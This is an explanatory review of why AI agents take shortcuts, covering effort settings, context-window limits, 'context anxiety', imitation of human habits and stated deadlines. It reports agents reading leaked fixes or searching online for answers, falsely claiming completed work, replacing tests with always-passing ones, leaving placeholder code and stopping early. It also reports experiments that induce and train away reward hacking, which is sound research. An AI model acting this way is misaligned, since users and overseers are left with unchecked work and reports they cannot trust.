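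Sun and colleagues ran eight models at different effort settings with the same tasks, instructions and harness, and used another model to label what the agents did at each step. On a set of software tasks, all eight models checked their work more at the highest setting than at the lowest, whether they passed the task at both settings or failed it at both. On command-line tasks that it passed at both settings, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 6.6 checks at the lower setting and 12.3 at the higher one. Longer runs naturally contain more checks, but evaluation's share of the agents' text also changed more than that of any other kind of behaviour.

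At higher effort, agents also looked up answers more often instead of working them out. The project history in the original software tasks accidentally included the correct fix, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at very high effort. After the researchers removed the history and blocked most of the internet, it still tried to find answers online on 68.2% of tasks at very high effort, and its success rate fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Helff and colleagues found a similar rise in shortcuts with effort on their train puzzles. So although a tight budget may lead to fewer checks, a generous one gives the agent more opportunity to find a way around the task.

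More checking did not always help. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the external test showed that it did not, while the low-effort run passed. Sun and colleagues ran each of these tasks only once per setting, so some of these reversals are due to chance.

When a task is easy enough, low effort does not reduce quality. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 got full marks on two programming tasks at all five effort settings. On one of them, the cost rose from $1.00 at the lowest setting to $4.37 at the second highest. Because every score was at the maximum, these tasks cannot show how much extra effort helps on harder ones.

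No experiment seems to have varied an agent's budget and counted false reports of completion. *AgentSWE* counted such reports without comparing budgets, while Sun and colleagues compared effort settings without counting the reports. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) makes a distinction that would be useful in such a test, between agents that claim success without a substantive check and agents whose own check passed although the work was wrong. If scarcity makes agents skip checks, the first kind should become more common as the budget shrinks.

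### Is a token limit like a deadline?

An operator working under a time limit usually must stop when time runs out, and knows this beforehand. A hidden hard cap stops an agent without warning, so the agent cannot work faster or skip less important steps as the end approaches. An advisory countdown shows the agent a limit but does not force it to stop. A hard cap with an accurate countdown is probably the closest counterpart to a human time limit, because the agent must stop and knows it.

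Agents can respond to such a countdown much as people do. Anthropic warns that if the budget is clearly too small, Claude may refuse the task, reduce its scope or stop early with a partial result. A developer can also cause this by accident with a countdown that falls too fast and so understates the remaining budget. Anthropic's documentation also describes a more useful response, in which the model summarises its findings and reports its progress before the budget runs out, as an operator does when handing over a half-finished job with a clear note.

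A length penalty resembles learning a job on a busy ward more than it resembles a deadline, because a worker who learned there may keep hurrying on a quiet ward. It also resembles pay per completed job, except that the agent keeps none of the tokens it saves.

Token limits also differ from deadlines because a user can buy more tokens by raising the cap on a paused session, whereas a nurse cannot pause an operation to get an extra hour. The amount of work a dollar cap allows depends on the model's price. On 44 levels of *SeVerus* where at least one of Sol's attempts ran out of money, Luna worked for a median of 79 minutes, spent $0.73 and solved 16.

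People who skip a safety check usually save themselves time, while a patient or passenger may bear the risk. When an agent skips a check, the user often gets both the saving and the risk. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) compared 18 runs of Claude Opus 4.7 at high effort with 18 at the next higher setting. The share of runs that were perfect at the first attempt rose from 28% to 89%, and the number of corrections that people had to request fell from 16 to 3. Many of the faults at the lower setting appeared as soon as someone tried to install or run the program, so one more test by the agent might have caught them. The study was observational, but it shows how saving tokens can create work for the user.

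Users are poorly placed to choose an effort setting. Sun and colleagues call effort a credence good, an economist's term for something whose value the buyer cannot judge even after buying it, like some car repairs. Users cannot tell from a successful result whether a cheaper setting would have worked. The provider also charges for reasoning tokens that users often cannot see, so it may benefit from too much effort as well as from too little.

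More effort also makes users wait longer. Sun and colleagues valued waiting time at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour and found that, for one model, it made up over 80% of the total cost at every setting they compared. They recommend starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if the result fails a check. With GPT-5.6 Sol, this raised success on the command-line tasks from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%, compared with always using the highest setting. However, this approach requires a reliable outside check.

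## What happens as the context window fills?

As an agent's context window fills with text, two problems can arise. The model may use the long text poorly and do worse work, which developers call context rot or long-context decline. It may also act as if it is near its limit and cut the work short, sometimes with plenty of room left. This is informally called context anxiety, though the term implies nothing about feelings. Both problems can appear in the same session, but they have different causes, so a remedy for one may do little for the other.

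### Why a long context makes work worse

In 2024 the largest context windows grew from about 128,000 tokens to a million. Breunig (2026) recalls in *The State of Context Engineering* that many people hoped developers could now put everything into the window and let the model sort it out. That did not work very well. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the number of tokens grows.

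Part of the explanation probably lies in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. At each step, the model gives every earlier token a score for how relevant it seems, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of a token = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

Suppose one token carries an instruction that the agent needs, and it scores 10 points higher than each of the others. Since exp(10) is about 22,000, the token gets 69% of the weight among 10,000 other tokens, 18% among 100,000 and 2% among a million. To keep its 69% among a million, it would need a lead of 14.6 points. Real models have many sets of attention weights and can learn to produce large leads, so the decline may be much less steep. But irrelevant text always takes some of the weight, and text that looks relevant takes more. Models have also trained less on very long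 texts, because most of their training text is short.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends asking the model to quote the relevant parts of long documents before it starts the task, which helps it ignore the rest. Quoting puts a short copy of the important text right next to where the model uses it.

The best evidence for the decline comes from experiments that keep the task the same and change only the length or structure of the text around it. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) cites several from 2024 in which models did substantially worse. Those models are now old, and newer ones handle long text better. Anthropic's documentation gives no figures for how fast its current models decline or where the decline starts. Working habits suggest that it starts well before the window is full, though they are not measurements. Claude Code now offers to summarise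 a session at 400,000 tokens even when the model has a window of a million, according to *Autocompact at 400k Feels About Right* (Spletzer, 2026). Spletzer, a software developer, tries to stay below 200,000.

Long-context decline can produce a shortcut without anything like a wish to save effort. Suppose a user asks at the start of a session for a full test run before each delivery. After 300,000 tokens of files and error messages, the model may give that request too little weight, skip the run and report that the work is finished. Summaries can have the same effect because they may leave out something important. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that it is hard to know which tokens later steps will need. If the summary omits the request for a test run, the agent cannot follow it. An operator who takes over from a colleague can likewise miss a check that the handover note doesn't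 mention.

Long contexts can also make an agent persist for too long. Breunig uses the term "context poisoning" for cases where an error gets into the context and the model keeps returning to it. In his example, a guard in the video game *Pokémon* lets the player pass in exchange for a drink, which is lemonade in the 1996 version and tea in the 2004 remake. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was playing a version without the tea, but it wrongly concluded that it needed some and spent many hours looking for it.

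### Shortcuts with room to spare

The best-known case of context anxiety involves Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, described it in a September 2025 post, *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5*. As the model approached the end of its context window, it began to summarise its work and make quicker decisions to finish. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Cognition saw the model cut corners or leave tasks unfinished when it believed it was running out of space, even when it had plenty left. It consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, though its estimates were very precise.

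The model was not careless in general. *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5* (Marcu, 2025) reports that it raised Devin's scores on Cognition's own tests by 12% and was very good at testing its own code. So the shortcuts seem to have depended on the model's estimate of how much context it had left.

Sonnet 4.5 was unusual in receiving a running count of its tokens. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* explains that the platform told the model the size of its window at the start, normally 200,000 tokens, and after each tool call reported how many it had used and how many remained. Anthropic compares a model without this information to a contestant in a cooking show without a clock. Anthropic trained the model to use the count to keep working until the end, which makes the early finishes more surprising. It is also unclear why the model's estimates were wrong when the platform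 kept giving it the correct count.

To fix this, Cognition switched on a test version of the window that held a million tokens, but stopped using it at 200,000. The model then behaved normally and the shortcuts disappeared. The platform reported a budget of a million tokens in this mode, so after 150,000 tokens of work the model would see 850,000 remaining instead of 50,000, although Cognition would stop it at the same point either way.

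Long-context decline cannot easily explain the difference, because the conversation could be equally long in both cases, but the model had been told about a different limit. However, Nolan's article doesn't count shortcuts before and after the change, and Cognition was trying to fix a product, not run an experiment. A proper test would vary the announced limit and the amount of text separately, and count skipped checks and false reports of completion in each condition.

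The cause of Sonnet 4.5's reaction is unknown. On the day of Cognition's report, Kellogg (2025), in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, guessed that Anthropic had trained the model inside Claude Code, because its habits of summarising and writing notes to files suited that harness. Length penalties in training might also have taught it to finish early. Or the model may have been in a state like the one in Anthropic's emotion study, where activation of the "desperate" vector rose as a model remarked on its shrinking token budget.

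### Summarising or starting again

Anthropic ran into the same problem when one of its engineers was building applications with agents that worked for hours. It describes two ways to deal with a full window. In compaction, the harness replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary, and the same agent continues. In a context reset, the harness clears the window and starts a new agent, which receives a structured note about the state of the work and the next steps.

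Compaction shortens the text, so it should reduce long-context decline. But even with compaction, Sonnet 4.5 continued to wrap up its work early. Resets solved the problem. Anthropic says this is because compaction doesn't give the agent a clean slate. The summary may have kept some of the agent's earlier remarks about running out of room, or its plan to finish soon, though a handover note could carry these over too.

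Resets use extra tokens, take time and complicate the harness, and the new agent has only the information in the note. Anthropic was able to drop them with its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, which worked through each application in one continuous session with automatic compaction. The engineer's account describes the behaviour as largely removed, while *Scaling Managed Agents* describes it as gone.

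Training may have removed the habit, or Opus 4.5 may have kept working simply because it had no count showing that its context window was nearly full. *Context windows* lists the models that receive a running token count, and Opus 4.5 is not among them. Comparing the two models with the same countdown would show which explanation is right.

Later guidance suggests that the habit did not disappear permanently. *Prompting best practices* still warns that Claude may try to wrap up its work near the context limit, and suggests telling it that the harness will compact the conversation and that it should not stop early. *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide to a newer model, advises developers not to show the model how many tokens remain or, if they must, to add that it has ample context and should not stop or suggest a new session. According to *Context windows*, most of Anthropic's newest models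 no longer receive the automatic count.

The problem is probably milder now than it was in 2025. Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier* reports that Cognition is willing to let Fable 5 work through the night. The story is an advertisement, but Cognition had to work around the problem in Sonnet 4.5.

### Six models and the Tower of Hanoi

*Lost in Context* is the first systematic study of context anxiety. Igbinedion and colleagues, who work at MIT, used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes

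2ⁿ − 1

moves, which is 3 moves for two disks, 127 for seven and 4,095 for twelve. The method is the same at every size, so the main thing that grows is the length of the answer.

The researchers gave six models 30 puzzles at each of nine sizes, from two to twelve disks, and asked them to write out every move. Because of connection errors, 1,585 of the 1,620 attempts were usable. Other language models then read the reasoning and looked for remarks that the answer would be too long to write out. The researchers classed a failure as driven by anxiety if the reasoning contained such a remark, and attributed other failures to a lack of ability.

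| Model | Share of failures driven by anxiety |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Sonnet 4.5, which caused Cognition so much trouble, ranks near the bottom. The two reports may therefore concern different behaviour. In the puzzles, a model estimated the length of one answer, whereas in Devin it had already done a lot of work and was tracking how close it was to a limit.

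To estimate the effect on accuracy, the researchers fitted the equation

Y = α + βC + μ + γ + ε.

Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and C indicates whether the judges found anxiety. The terms μ and γ account for differences between models and between puzzle sizes, α is a baseline, and ε is the remaining error. β was −0.153, so anxious attempts were correct 15.3 percentage points less often than other attempts by the same model at the same number of disks.

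Some of this gap is almost inevitable, because a model that declares the answer too long and doesn't write it out has failed by definition. The anxious comments also didn't occur at random across attempts. A model that loses its place in the puzzle may both get the answer wrong and start commenting on the length.

The result for correct answers is harder to explain by pressure. Those with signs of anxiety were about 2,300 tokens, or 54%, longer than those without. Wrong answers with such signs were also longer. Haste alone should have the opposite effect, as it did in Payne's gambling experiment, where a time limit made students look at less information. Igbinedion and colleagues think that worry about limits makes the models less efficient. Another explanation is that a longer text has more places where a remark about length can occur, so the judges would find more signs of anxiety in long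 answers even if anxiety had no effect on length.

The pattern also did not hold in the study's second task, where the models had to find the shortest route through a square grid with obstacles. Attempts that showed signs of anxiety were again less accurate, but among correct answers, those with signs of anxiety were shorter than those without. So context anxiety has no consistent effect on answer length.

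### Were the models wrong to worry?

Context anxiety means a model treats its context limit as nearer than it is, so the study must show that the models had enough room. They clearly did for small puzzles. A seven-disk solution takes about 1,650 tokens at the study's estimate of 13 tokens per move, and the models could write at least 60,000. The largest grid needed only 24 moves.

But it isn't true of all the puzzles. Claude models use about 25 tokens per move, so a twelve-disk solution would take about 102,000 tokens, and their limit in the study was 64,000. Sonnet 3.7 refused nearly all of the hardest puzzles, and it could not have finished them within that limit. By the study's accuracy figures, twelve-disk puzzles account for about a third of Sonnet 3.7's failures. DeepSeek R1 could just have fitted the moves into its 60,000 tokens, with about 7,000 left for reasoning.

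The accuracy figures are a little doubtful. Sonnet 4.5 reportedly solved 2% of the twelve-disk puzzles, but it should have been unable to solve any within its limit. There were 30 puzzles of each size, so a single success would be 3.3%.

The researchers also tried to measure whether the models misjudged length, by dividing each model's estimate of the tokens a task needed by the number it actually used. Models overestimated by about 24% when they showed anxiety and underestimated by 19% when they did not. The overestimates would fit Cognition's report, because overestimating what a task needs makes the limit look nearer, as does underestimating what is left.

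However, the researchers asked for the estimate after the model had finished. They gave the model its own solution and asked it to count the tokens in the final answer, leaving out the reasoning. Deciding in advance whether a solution will fit is a different judgement. If the model had given up, it was estimating the length of whatever it had written instead of a solution. The figures therefore link anxious remarks to poor token counting, but they don't show that a wrong forecast made the model stop.

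Anxiety is also hard to recognise from words alone. The judges counted any remark that writing out the full answer would be impractical as anxiety. Such a remark may reflect doubt that there is enough room, or an assumption that nobody wants to read 4,095 moves. A model could also stop early without mentioning length. On a sample of 50 attempts, the judges missed 20% of the cases that people had identified and raised a false alarm in 21% of the others. The people often disagreed among themselves too, scoring 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

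The puzzles each had a single long answer, and the models tested are no longer current. In ordinary agent work, the text comes in pieces and includes tool results, and nobody can calculate the required length beforehand. Many of the failures would not count as shortcuts in the sense used here, because a model that openly declines to write out the moves isn't presenting the job as finished. The cut corners in Cognition's report are closer to shortcuts in this sense, but the report offers less data.

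### Training the worry away

Igbinedion and colleagues then tested whether training could change the behaviour in a seventh model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They collected correct solutions from this model and from stronger ones, discarded those with signs of anxiety, and trained the model to reproduce the reasoning in the rest. The training puzzles had even numbers of disks, and the test puzzles had odd numbers. They also trained a second copy on all the correct solutions, including those with signs of anxiety.

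| Task | Before training | Trained on anxiety-free reasoning | Trained on all correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 disks | 96.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| 5 disks | 76.7% | 83.3% | 46.7% |
| 7 disks | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0% |
| 5×5 grid | 3.3% | 30.0% | 23.3% |
| 7×7 grid | 0% | 6.7% | 0% |
| 9×9 grid | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Signs of anxiety became about half as common. On the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks, the rate fell from 0.63 to 0.34. Accuracy barely improved there. Out of 30 puzzles of each size, the model solved two more with five disks and one more with seven. On the 5×5 grid, it went from one success to nine, but the copy trained on all correct reasoning reached seven, so most of that improvement did not depend on removing the anxious examples.

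The comparison between the two trained copies at five disks is more impressive. One solved 25 puzzles and the other 14, despite having the same amount of training data and the same settings. Reasoning that contains worries about length seems to be bad training data, even when it ends in a correct answer. However, the comparison covers only one training run of each kind.

The results also show that the model could drop much of this behaviour without losing accuracy. It mainly gained persistence. After training, it sometimes reasoned for up to 38,000 tokens before giving a wrong answer. A user who pays by the token might have preferred an early, honest refusal.

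### Is a full context like fatigue?

Human fatigue builds up with work, as the decline in hand-washing over a hospital shift suggests. An agent's performance can also decline as it works, because each step adds text to its context. But this decline depends on the length of the context rather than the amount of work done, so an agent that receives half a million tokens of documents can have the problem on its first step.

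Sonnet 4.5's context anxiety depended on how close it was to an announced limit, so the same amount of work could trigger it under one limit and not under another. In the Tower of Hanoi, a model could decide that the answer was too long before writing any moves. People may also dread a long job beforehand, but the work doesn't tire them until they start doing it.

A pause does not clear an agent's context window. A reset does, but the agent then keeps only what is in the handover note. A reset is therefore more like a change of shift between nurses than a break, after which the same nurse still remembers her patients. Compaction lets the agent remember more of its earlier work, but it did not stop Sonnet 4.5 from finishing early.

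Context anxiety differs from fatigue most clearly in that it depends on what the model believes about its remaining room, where "believes" means only the number it acts on. Cognition removed the shortcuts by making the model think that it had far more room, whereas telling a tired nurse that her shift has many more hours to run would do little to relieve her fatigue. Beliefs may matter somewhat to fatigue too, if it is a loss of willingness, as Kurzban and colleagues argue. But context anxiety is more like an operator rushing because the clock on the wall is fast. Long-context decline should not depend on what the model believes about its limit, so in this respect it is more like fatigue.

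Developers can also change these behaviours from one model to the next, whereas hospitals cannot change nurses' need for sleep. Long-context decline has been more persistent than context anxiety. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 became much better at finding information in long contexts, but its advice to keep the window uncluttered still applies to its current models. Context anxiety was strong in Sonnet 4.5 and largely absent in Opus 4.5, but the prompting guide for Fable 5 addresses it again. Precautions against it can therefore go out of date quickly. When Anthropic ran Opus 4.5 in the harness it had built for Sonnet 4.5, the resets had become "dead weight".

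## Do agents copy human shortcuts?

An agent that hurries because its context window seems nearly full behaves much like a person short of time, and it may have learned this from people. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and tired, busy and careless people wrote much of that text. If agents' shortcuts come from it, the human causes of shortcuts still matter indirectly. The evidence that imitation causes shortcuts is weaker than the evidence that reward does. Imitation probably explains why agents first try a shortcut better than why they keep taking it.

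### From prediction to imitation

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss:

loss = −Σ log p(next token | text so far)

The loss is low when the model gives high probabilities to the tokens the writer chose, whether or not the writer was right. If a programmer wrote "all tests pass" without running them, the model gets a lower loss by predicting that sentence.

It also does better if it can tell what kind of person is writing. With only two kinds, the probability of a shortcut is

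p(shortcut) = p(hurried) × p(shortcut | hurried) + p(careful) × p(shortcut | careful),

where p(hurried) and p(careful) depend on the text so far. Suppose hurried programmers skip the final test 30% of the time and careful ones 2%. If a tidy session leaves a 10% chance that the writer is in a hurry, the model should expect a skipped test 4.8% of the time. After a string of failed tests and half-finished fixes, the chance of a hurried writer might be 60%, and the figure rises to 18.8%. Models do not literally do this sum, and later training pushes them towards the part of a helpful assistant. But pretraining favours a model that behaves as if it did.

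An agent could copy a single habit, such as leaving a placeholder comment where code should go or disabling a failing test, because that habit often follows similar text in its training data. Or it could play a person under pressure, in which case several habits should change together, with fewer checks, shorter explanations and more excuses. Models inherit emotion representations from pretraining, which would help them do this. Playing a person could also explain why the model that got stuck on the elastic rope blamed time constraints that did not exist, since students write such things in exams.

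### Placeholder code and the winter break

In late 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy. It refused tasks, or wrote part of a program and left a comment such as "add logic here" in place of the rest. The developer of Aider, a coding tool, built a test to measure this habit in GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had released that November. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes 89 tasks in which the model had to move a long piece of code to another place in a Python file.

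The model left placeholder comments in 12 tasks with Aider's usual edit format and in four with unified diffs, a format that programs normally read. Aider suggests that the model wrote more rigorously with diffs because it was no longer writing as if to a person. That fits the idea that the model was copying a human habit. People explaining code to each other normally leave out the obvious parts, which can be considerate, but a program that applies edits needs every line.

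The new format did more than reduce laziness, though. The overall score rose from 20% to 61%, or about 36 more tasks, while the number of tasks with placeholder comments fell by only eight. Much of the improvement may have come from the new format being easier for the model to use correctly. Prompts that said the user was blind, had no hands and would tip $2,000 lowered the scores.

Another explanation for the laziness was that ChatGPT had learned from its training text that people slow down in December. Rob Lynch, a developer, tested this by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task with either a May or a December date in its instructions. He collected 477 answers for each month. The December answers were about 5% shorter on average, a highly significant difference on a t-test.

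Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected that the answer lengths did not follow the bell curve that a t-test assumes. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that Arawjo ran a test suited to such data and found no difference. With 477 answers per group, a t-test is usually reliable even when the data do not follow a bell curve, so the objection alone does not settle the question. But a real seasonal habit should show up on more than one kind of test, and Lynch used only one prompt. A slightly shorter program may also be just as complete.

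Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* called the winter break hypothesis "not proven" at the time, and quoted OpenAI as saying that the change was not intentional and that it was looking into a fix. By February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT should now be much less lazy, according to Fortune (2024). This did not settle the cause, because the holidays had also ended by then. The hypothesis was attractive but never got good evidence.

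### Documents about cheating

A better test changes what a model reads in training and then measures how the model behaves. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues ran such a test at Anthropic in 2025. They used another model to write two large collections of documents, one about a fictional world where Claude always hacks its reward when it can and one about a world where it never does. The documents discussed reward hacking but contained no examples of it, so the trained model could not copy a particular trick from them.

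The researchers further trained several pretrained models on either 150 million tokens of pro-hacking text or 92 million tokens of anti-hacking text. They then gave the models slightly leading requests. One asked for a highly persuasive review of a phone, and a response counted as hacking if it exaggerated the phone's features or played down reported faults. A separate evaluation gave the models simple programming problems and showed them the grading code, which had a flaw that let them replace the test with one that always passes.

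| | No added documents | Claude always hacks | Claude never hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model, leading requests | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku, leading requests | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku, attempts to replace the test | 0.02% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

The documents also changed the models' written reasoning. In the largest model, the share of responses containing reasoning about how to get more reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3% after the pro-hacking documents. It also rose to 2.2% after the anti-hacking documents, partly because some of them described following the user's intent as the best way to maximise reward.

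These results support the idea that a model can take on the behaviour of a character it has read about. But the character was Claude, not a hurried programmer, and the researchers added an unnaturally large amount of the documents at the end of pretraining. One model also did not hack more after the pro-hacking documents, and another, the smallest, did not hack less after the anti-hacking ones. Hu and colleagues present the work as preliminary.

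Later training undid most of the effect. The researchers trained the Haiku models either on example conversations or with RL that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. Attempts to replace the test fell to zero or nearly zero. Small differences in hacking on the leading requests remained, though some may have been due to chance. The effects lasted better after RL than after training on conversations. Hu and colleagues think this is because RL uses text the model writes itself, while example conversations show it how someone else would answer.

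*School of Reward Hacks* (2025) tested copying more directly by training models on examples of harmless hacks. A model that hacks after such training can learn the behaviour from demonstrations, but this does not show that agents learn their shortcuts from ordinary text, where bad examples are mixed with many honest ones.

### Human hours and human bedtimes

Agents might also copy human estimates of how long work takes. Programmers report that coding agents plan a job in phases of days or weeks, stop to ask whether to go on, and then finish the next phase in minutes. An agent that estimates the remaining time as if a person were doing the work may stop early or choose a quick patch over a proper repair.

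Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times too long and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too long. Two small open models underestimated, but they also ran more slowly. After finishing, GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8, GPT-5 estimated 32 for tasks that had taken 19, and OLMo3-7B estimated 30 for tasks that had taken 27. These estimates differ much less than the actual times do, as one would expect if the models had learned roughly how long such tasks should take but had no measure of their own speed.

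Newer agents are better at predicting how long their work will take. For *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) collected agents' forecasts for 222 tasks and timed the agents on the same tasks in separate runs. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol all had a median forecast of 15 minutes, and their median times were 13, 10 and 6 minutes, respectively. People usually err in the other direction and underestimate how long their own work will take.

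Agents don't simply give human time estimates for their own work, either. In a smaller study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5 and Sol how long either they or a skilled professional would need. Fable's estimates for the professional were about four times as long as for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. For one very large job, rebuilding a program called LuaJIT, Fable estimated 240,000 minutes for a person and 480 for itself, which is exactly an eight-hour working day. Sol estimated half a day for itself. These may just be round numbers, but they also fit the schedule of people who work office hours.

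It is unclear whether such estimates make agents stop. *AgentTime* collected the forecasts and the work in separate sessions, so it cannot link a long forecast to an early finish. In its preliminary runs on rebuilding programs from scratch, Sol often stopped after about thirty minutes, almost regardless of the program's complexity, and scored 82.0%. Claude Opus 5 worked for a median of 93 minutes and scored 96.8%. Sol's stopping point looks like a habit, but a length penalty in training could produce it without any human example to copy.

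Claude has also suggested that users stop and go to sleep. In May 2026, *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that nobody, including Anthropic, seemed to fully understand why. Claude may be copying people, who say such things to each other late at night. But Noqta's *Anthropic Explains Why Claude Keeps Telling Users to Go to Sleep* (2026) links the advice to an instruction to look after users' wellbeing, and mentions a case at 10:47 in the morning. An Anthropic employee called it a "character tic". The advice concerns the user's rest, not the agent's, so it is weak evidence that agents copy human tiredness.

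### Telling imitation from reward

If agents learn shortcuts by imitation, they should take some before any RL. Hu and colleagues tested models without the added documents. The pretrained models hacked on 4–5% of the leading requests, mostly by means such as exaggeration, which people use all the time. Haiku, after a little RL that rewarded only the format of its answers, tried to replace the test in two of 10,000 attempts. So imitation alone seems to produce a fair amount of exaggeration and very little tampering with tests, at least in those models.

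Most models in use today cannot provide such a clean starting point. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gives this reason for choosing two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, which it describes as belonging to the last generation before developers routinely used RL with automatically checked answers. In a newer model, a shortcut that appears before an experiment's own training may be left over from the developer's training. The same caution applies to the results of Khursheed and colleagues. Their models rarely hacked before the experiment's RL, but OpenAI had already used RL to train the model they started with. One version also gamed written tasks from *School of Reward Hacks* far more often than it cheated on short programming problems, so its starting rate of hacking depended heavily on the test.

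How a shortcut spreads during RL can also help separate the causes. Reward, unlike imitation alone, would explain why a shortcut becomes more common as training goes on and why the increase depends on the grader. In the train puzzles, only the model with the lax checker learned to list trains by name, which is good evidence for reward. In the runs by Deng and colleagues, how often a model hacked at the start did not reliably predict how soon hacking took over.

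The kind of shortcut an agent takes is harder to interpret. One that no person would take would suggest that it came from reward rather than from copying people, but clear examples are hard to find. Students also write their own passing tests, and workers also wait out the clock. *AgentTime* asked agents to work for a set time, and in 14 of 158 runs that the researchers could classify, GPT-6 Astra appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep. In another run, Fable 5.1 was asked to work for 75 seconds, had its answer after about 20, and kept checking the clock until the time was up. Waiting like this looks very human, but an agent that had only learned to obey instructions about time might do the same.

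Habits that people have but graders do not reward are stronger evidence that agents copy people. A reward for correct answers does not encourage agents to blame a time limit that does not exist or to estimate a job in human working days. Placeholder code is similar evidence when it makes a program fail its tests, because RL on working code should remove it. But the proof checker accepted the kind of placeholders that agents left in the *SeVerus* proofs, so reward could have preserved those.

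### First attempts and selection

The two causes can easily work together. RL can reinforce only what a model does in training, so imitation would supply a range of possible shortcuts, and RL would reinforce those that pass the grader.

Very little imitation is enough for a large training run to reinforce a shortcut. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes RL with 1,568 tasks and 16 attempts at each, or 25,088 attempts per training step. At the ordinary Haiku model's rate of 0.02%, a run of that size would contain about five attempts per step to replace a test. At the rate of the Haiku model trained on pro-hacking documents, it would contain about 23. None of the ordinary model's attempts worked, but 0.03% of the other model's responses succeeded, so RL would have seven or eight successes per step to reinforce. Xiaomi's models and tasks are different,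 so these numbers only illustrate the scale.

Hu and colleagues ran a small test of the combination. They took models that had been trained on the documents and trained them further on ordinary helpful conversations until they showed little reasoning about reward. They then used RL with a grader that accepted both honest and hacked solutions. All the models hacked more afterwards, including those trained on no documents, but the ones trained on the pro-hacking documents reasoned about reward far more often. The conversation training had hidden this effect of the documents, and RL brought it out.

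Xiaomi's developers tried to address both causes. In early experiments, their models often found published fixes instead of repairing the software themselves. One agent, asked to fix an old version of pytest, a testing tool, installed a newer release and read the answer in its code. Programmers do this every day, and in an ordinary job it would be sensible. It became a shortcut only because the task was to work out the fix from the bug report, so an agent can cheat even when it copies good human practice.

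To reduce first attempts, the developers turned such cases into examples for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL. In each example, the model produces the faulty reasoning, recognises what is wrong with it, and continues the task as specified. Because the examples include the mistake, the model learns to correct a tempting thought and not merely to avoid writing it. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that these examples improved the model's behaviour but gives no figure for the improvement.

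The developers removed leaked answers from the tasks, cut off network access and had a separate agent search for loopholes, so that RL would not reinforce the hacks that remained. The agent found many loopholes that the models had not used in training. A grader also set the reward for confirmed hacks to zero. With these defences in place, confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the main RL run. This figure does not show how much the mid-training examples contributed, and it excludes any hacks that the grader missed.

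Without that grader, different habits became more common during RL. The agents wrote more code that hid errors, relaxed its checks on input or added speculative fixes. Programmers will recognise these habits from code written in a rush before a deadline. The models had probably seen thousands of examples in their training text, but the habits spread when RL rewarded passing the tests.

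## Why do agents cut corners when told of a deadline?

Programmers write rushed code before a deadline because they are running out of time. An agent whose prompt mentions a deadline can usually work for just as long and write just as many tokens as it could without one, and nothing happens to it when the deadline passes. Urgency, deadlines and penalties that reach an agent only as words in its input are called stated pressure. Stated pressure cannot cut the agent off as a real token limit can, but it can still change how the agent works and whether it follows the rules.

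### Telling the time and reading about it

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of agents negotiated a job offer against a real clock. One agent played the hiring manager and the other the candidate, and they had to agree on several points, such as salary, signing bonus and start date. Each had a private table of what every option was worth to it. They had 240, 300 or 360 seconds, and the software deducted speaking time for each message at 150 words a minute.

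When OpenAI's GPT-5.1-chat-latest was told only the total time at the start, it reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations (4%). When each message also showed the seconds remaining, it reached a deal in 97 of 300 (32%). Offers were worth about the same in both conditions, and negotiations were about equally long. The main difference was that agents accepted offers more readily when they could see the time remaining. With a limit of five to nine turns instead of a time limit, they reached a deal in 98–100% of negotiations. An agent can count turns by reading the conversation, but it can't measure elapsed time that way.

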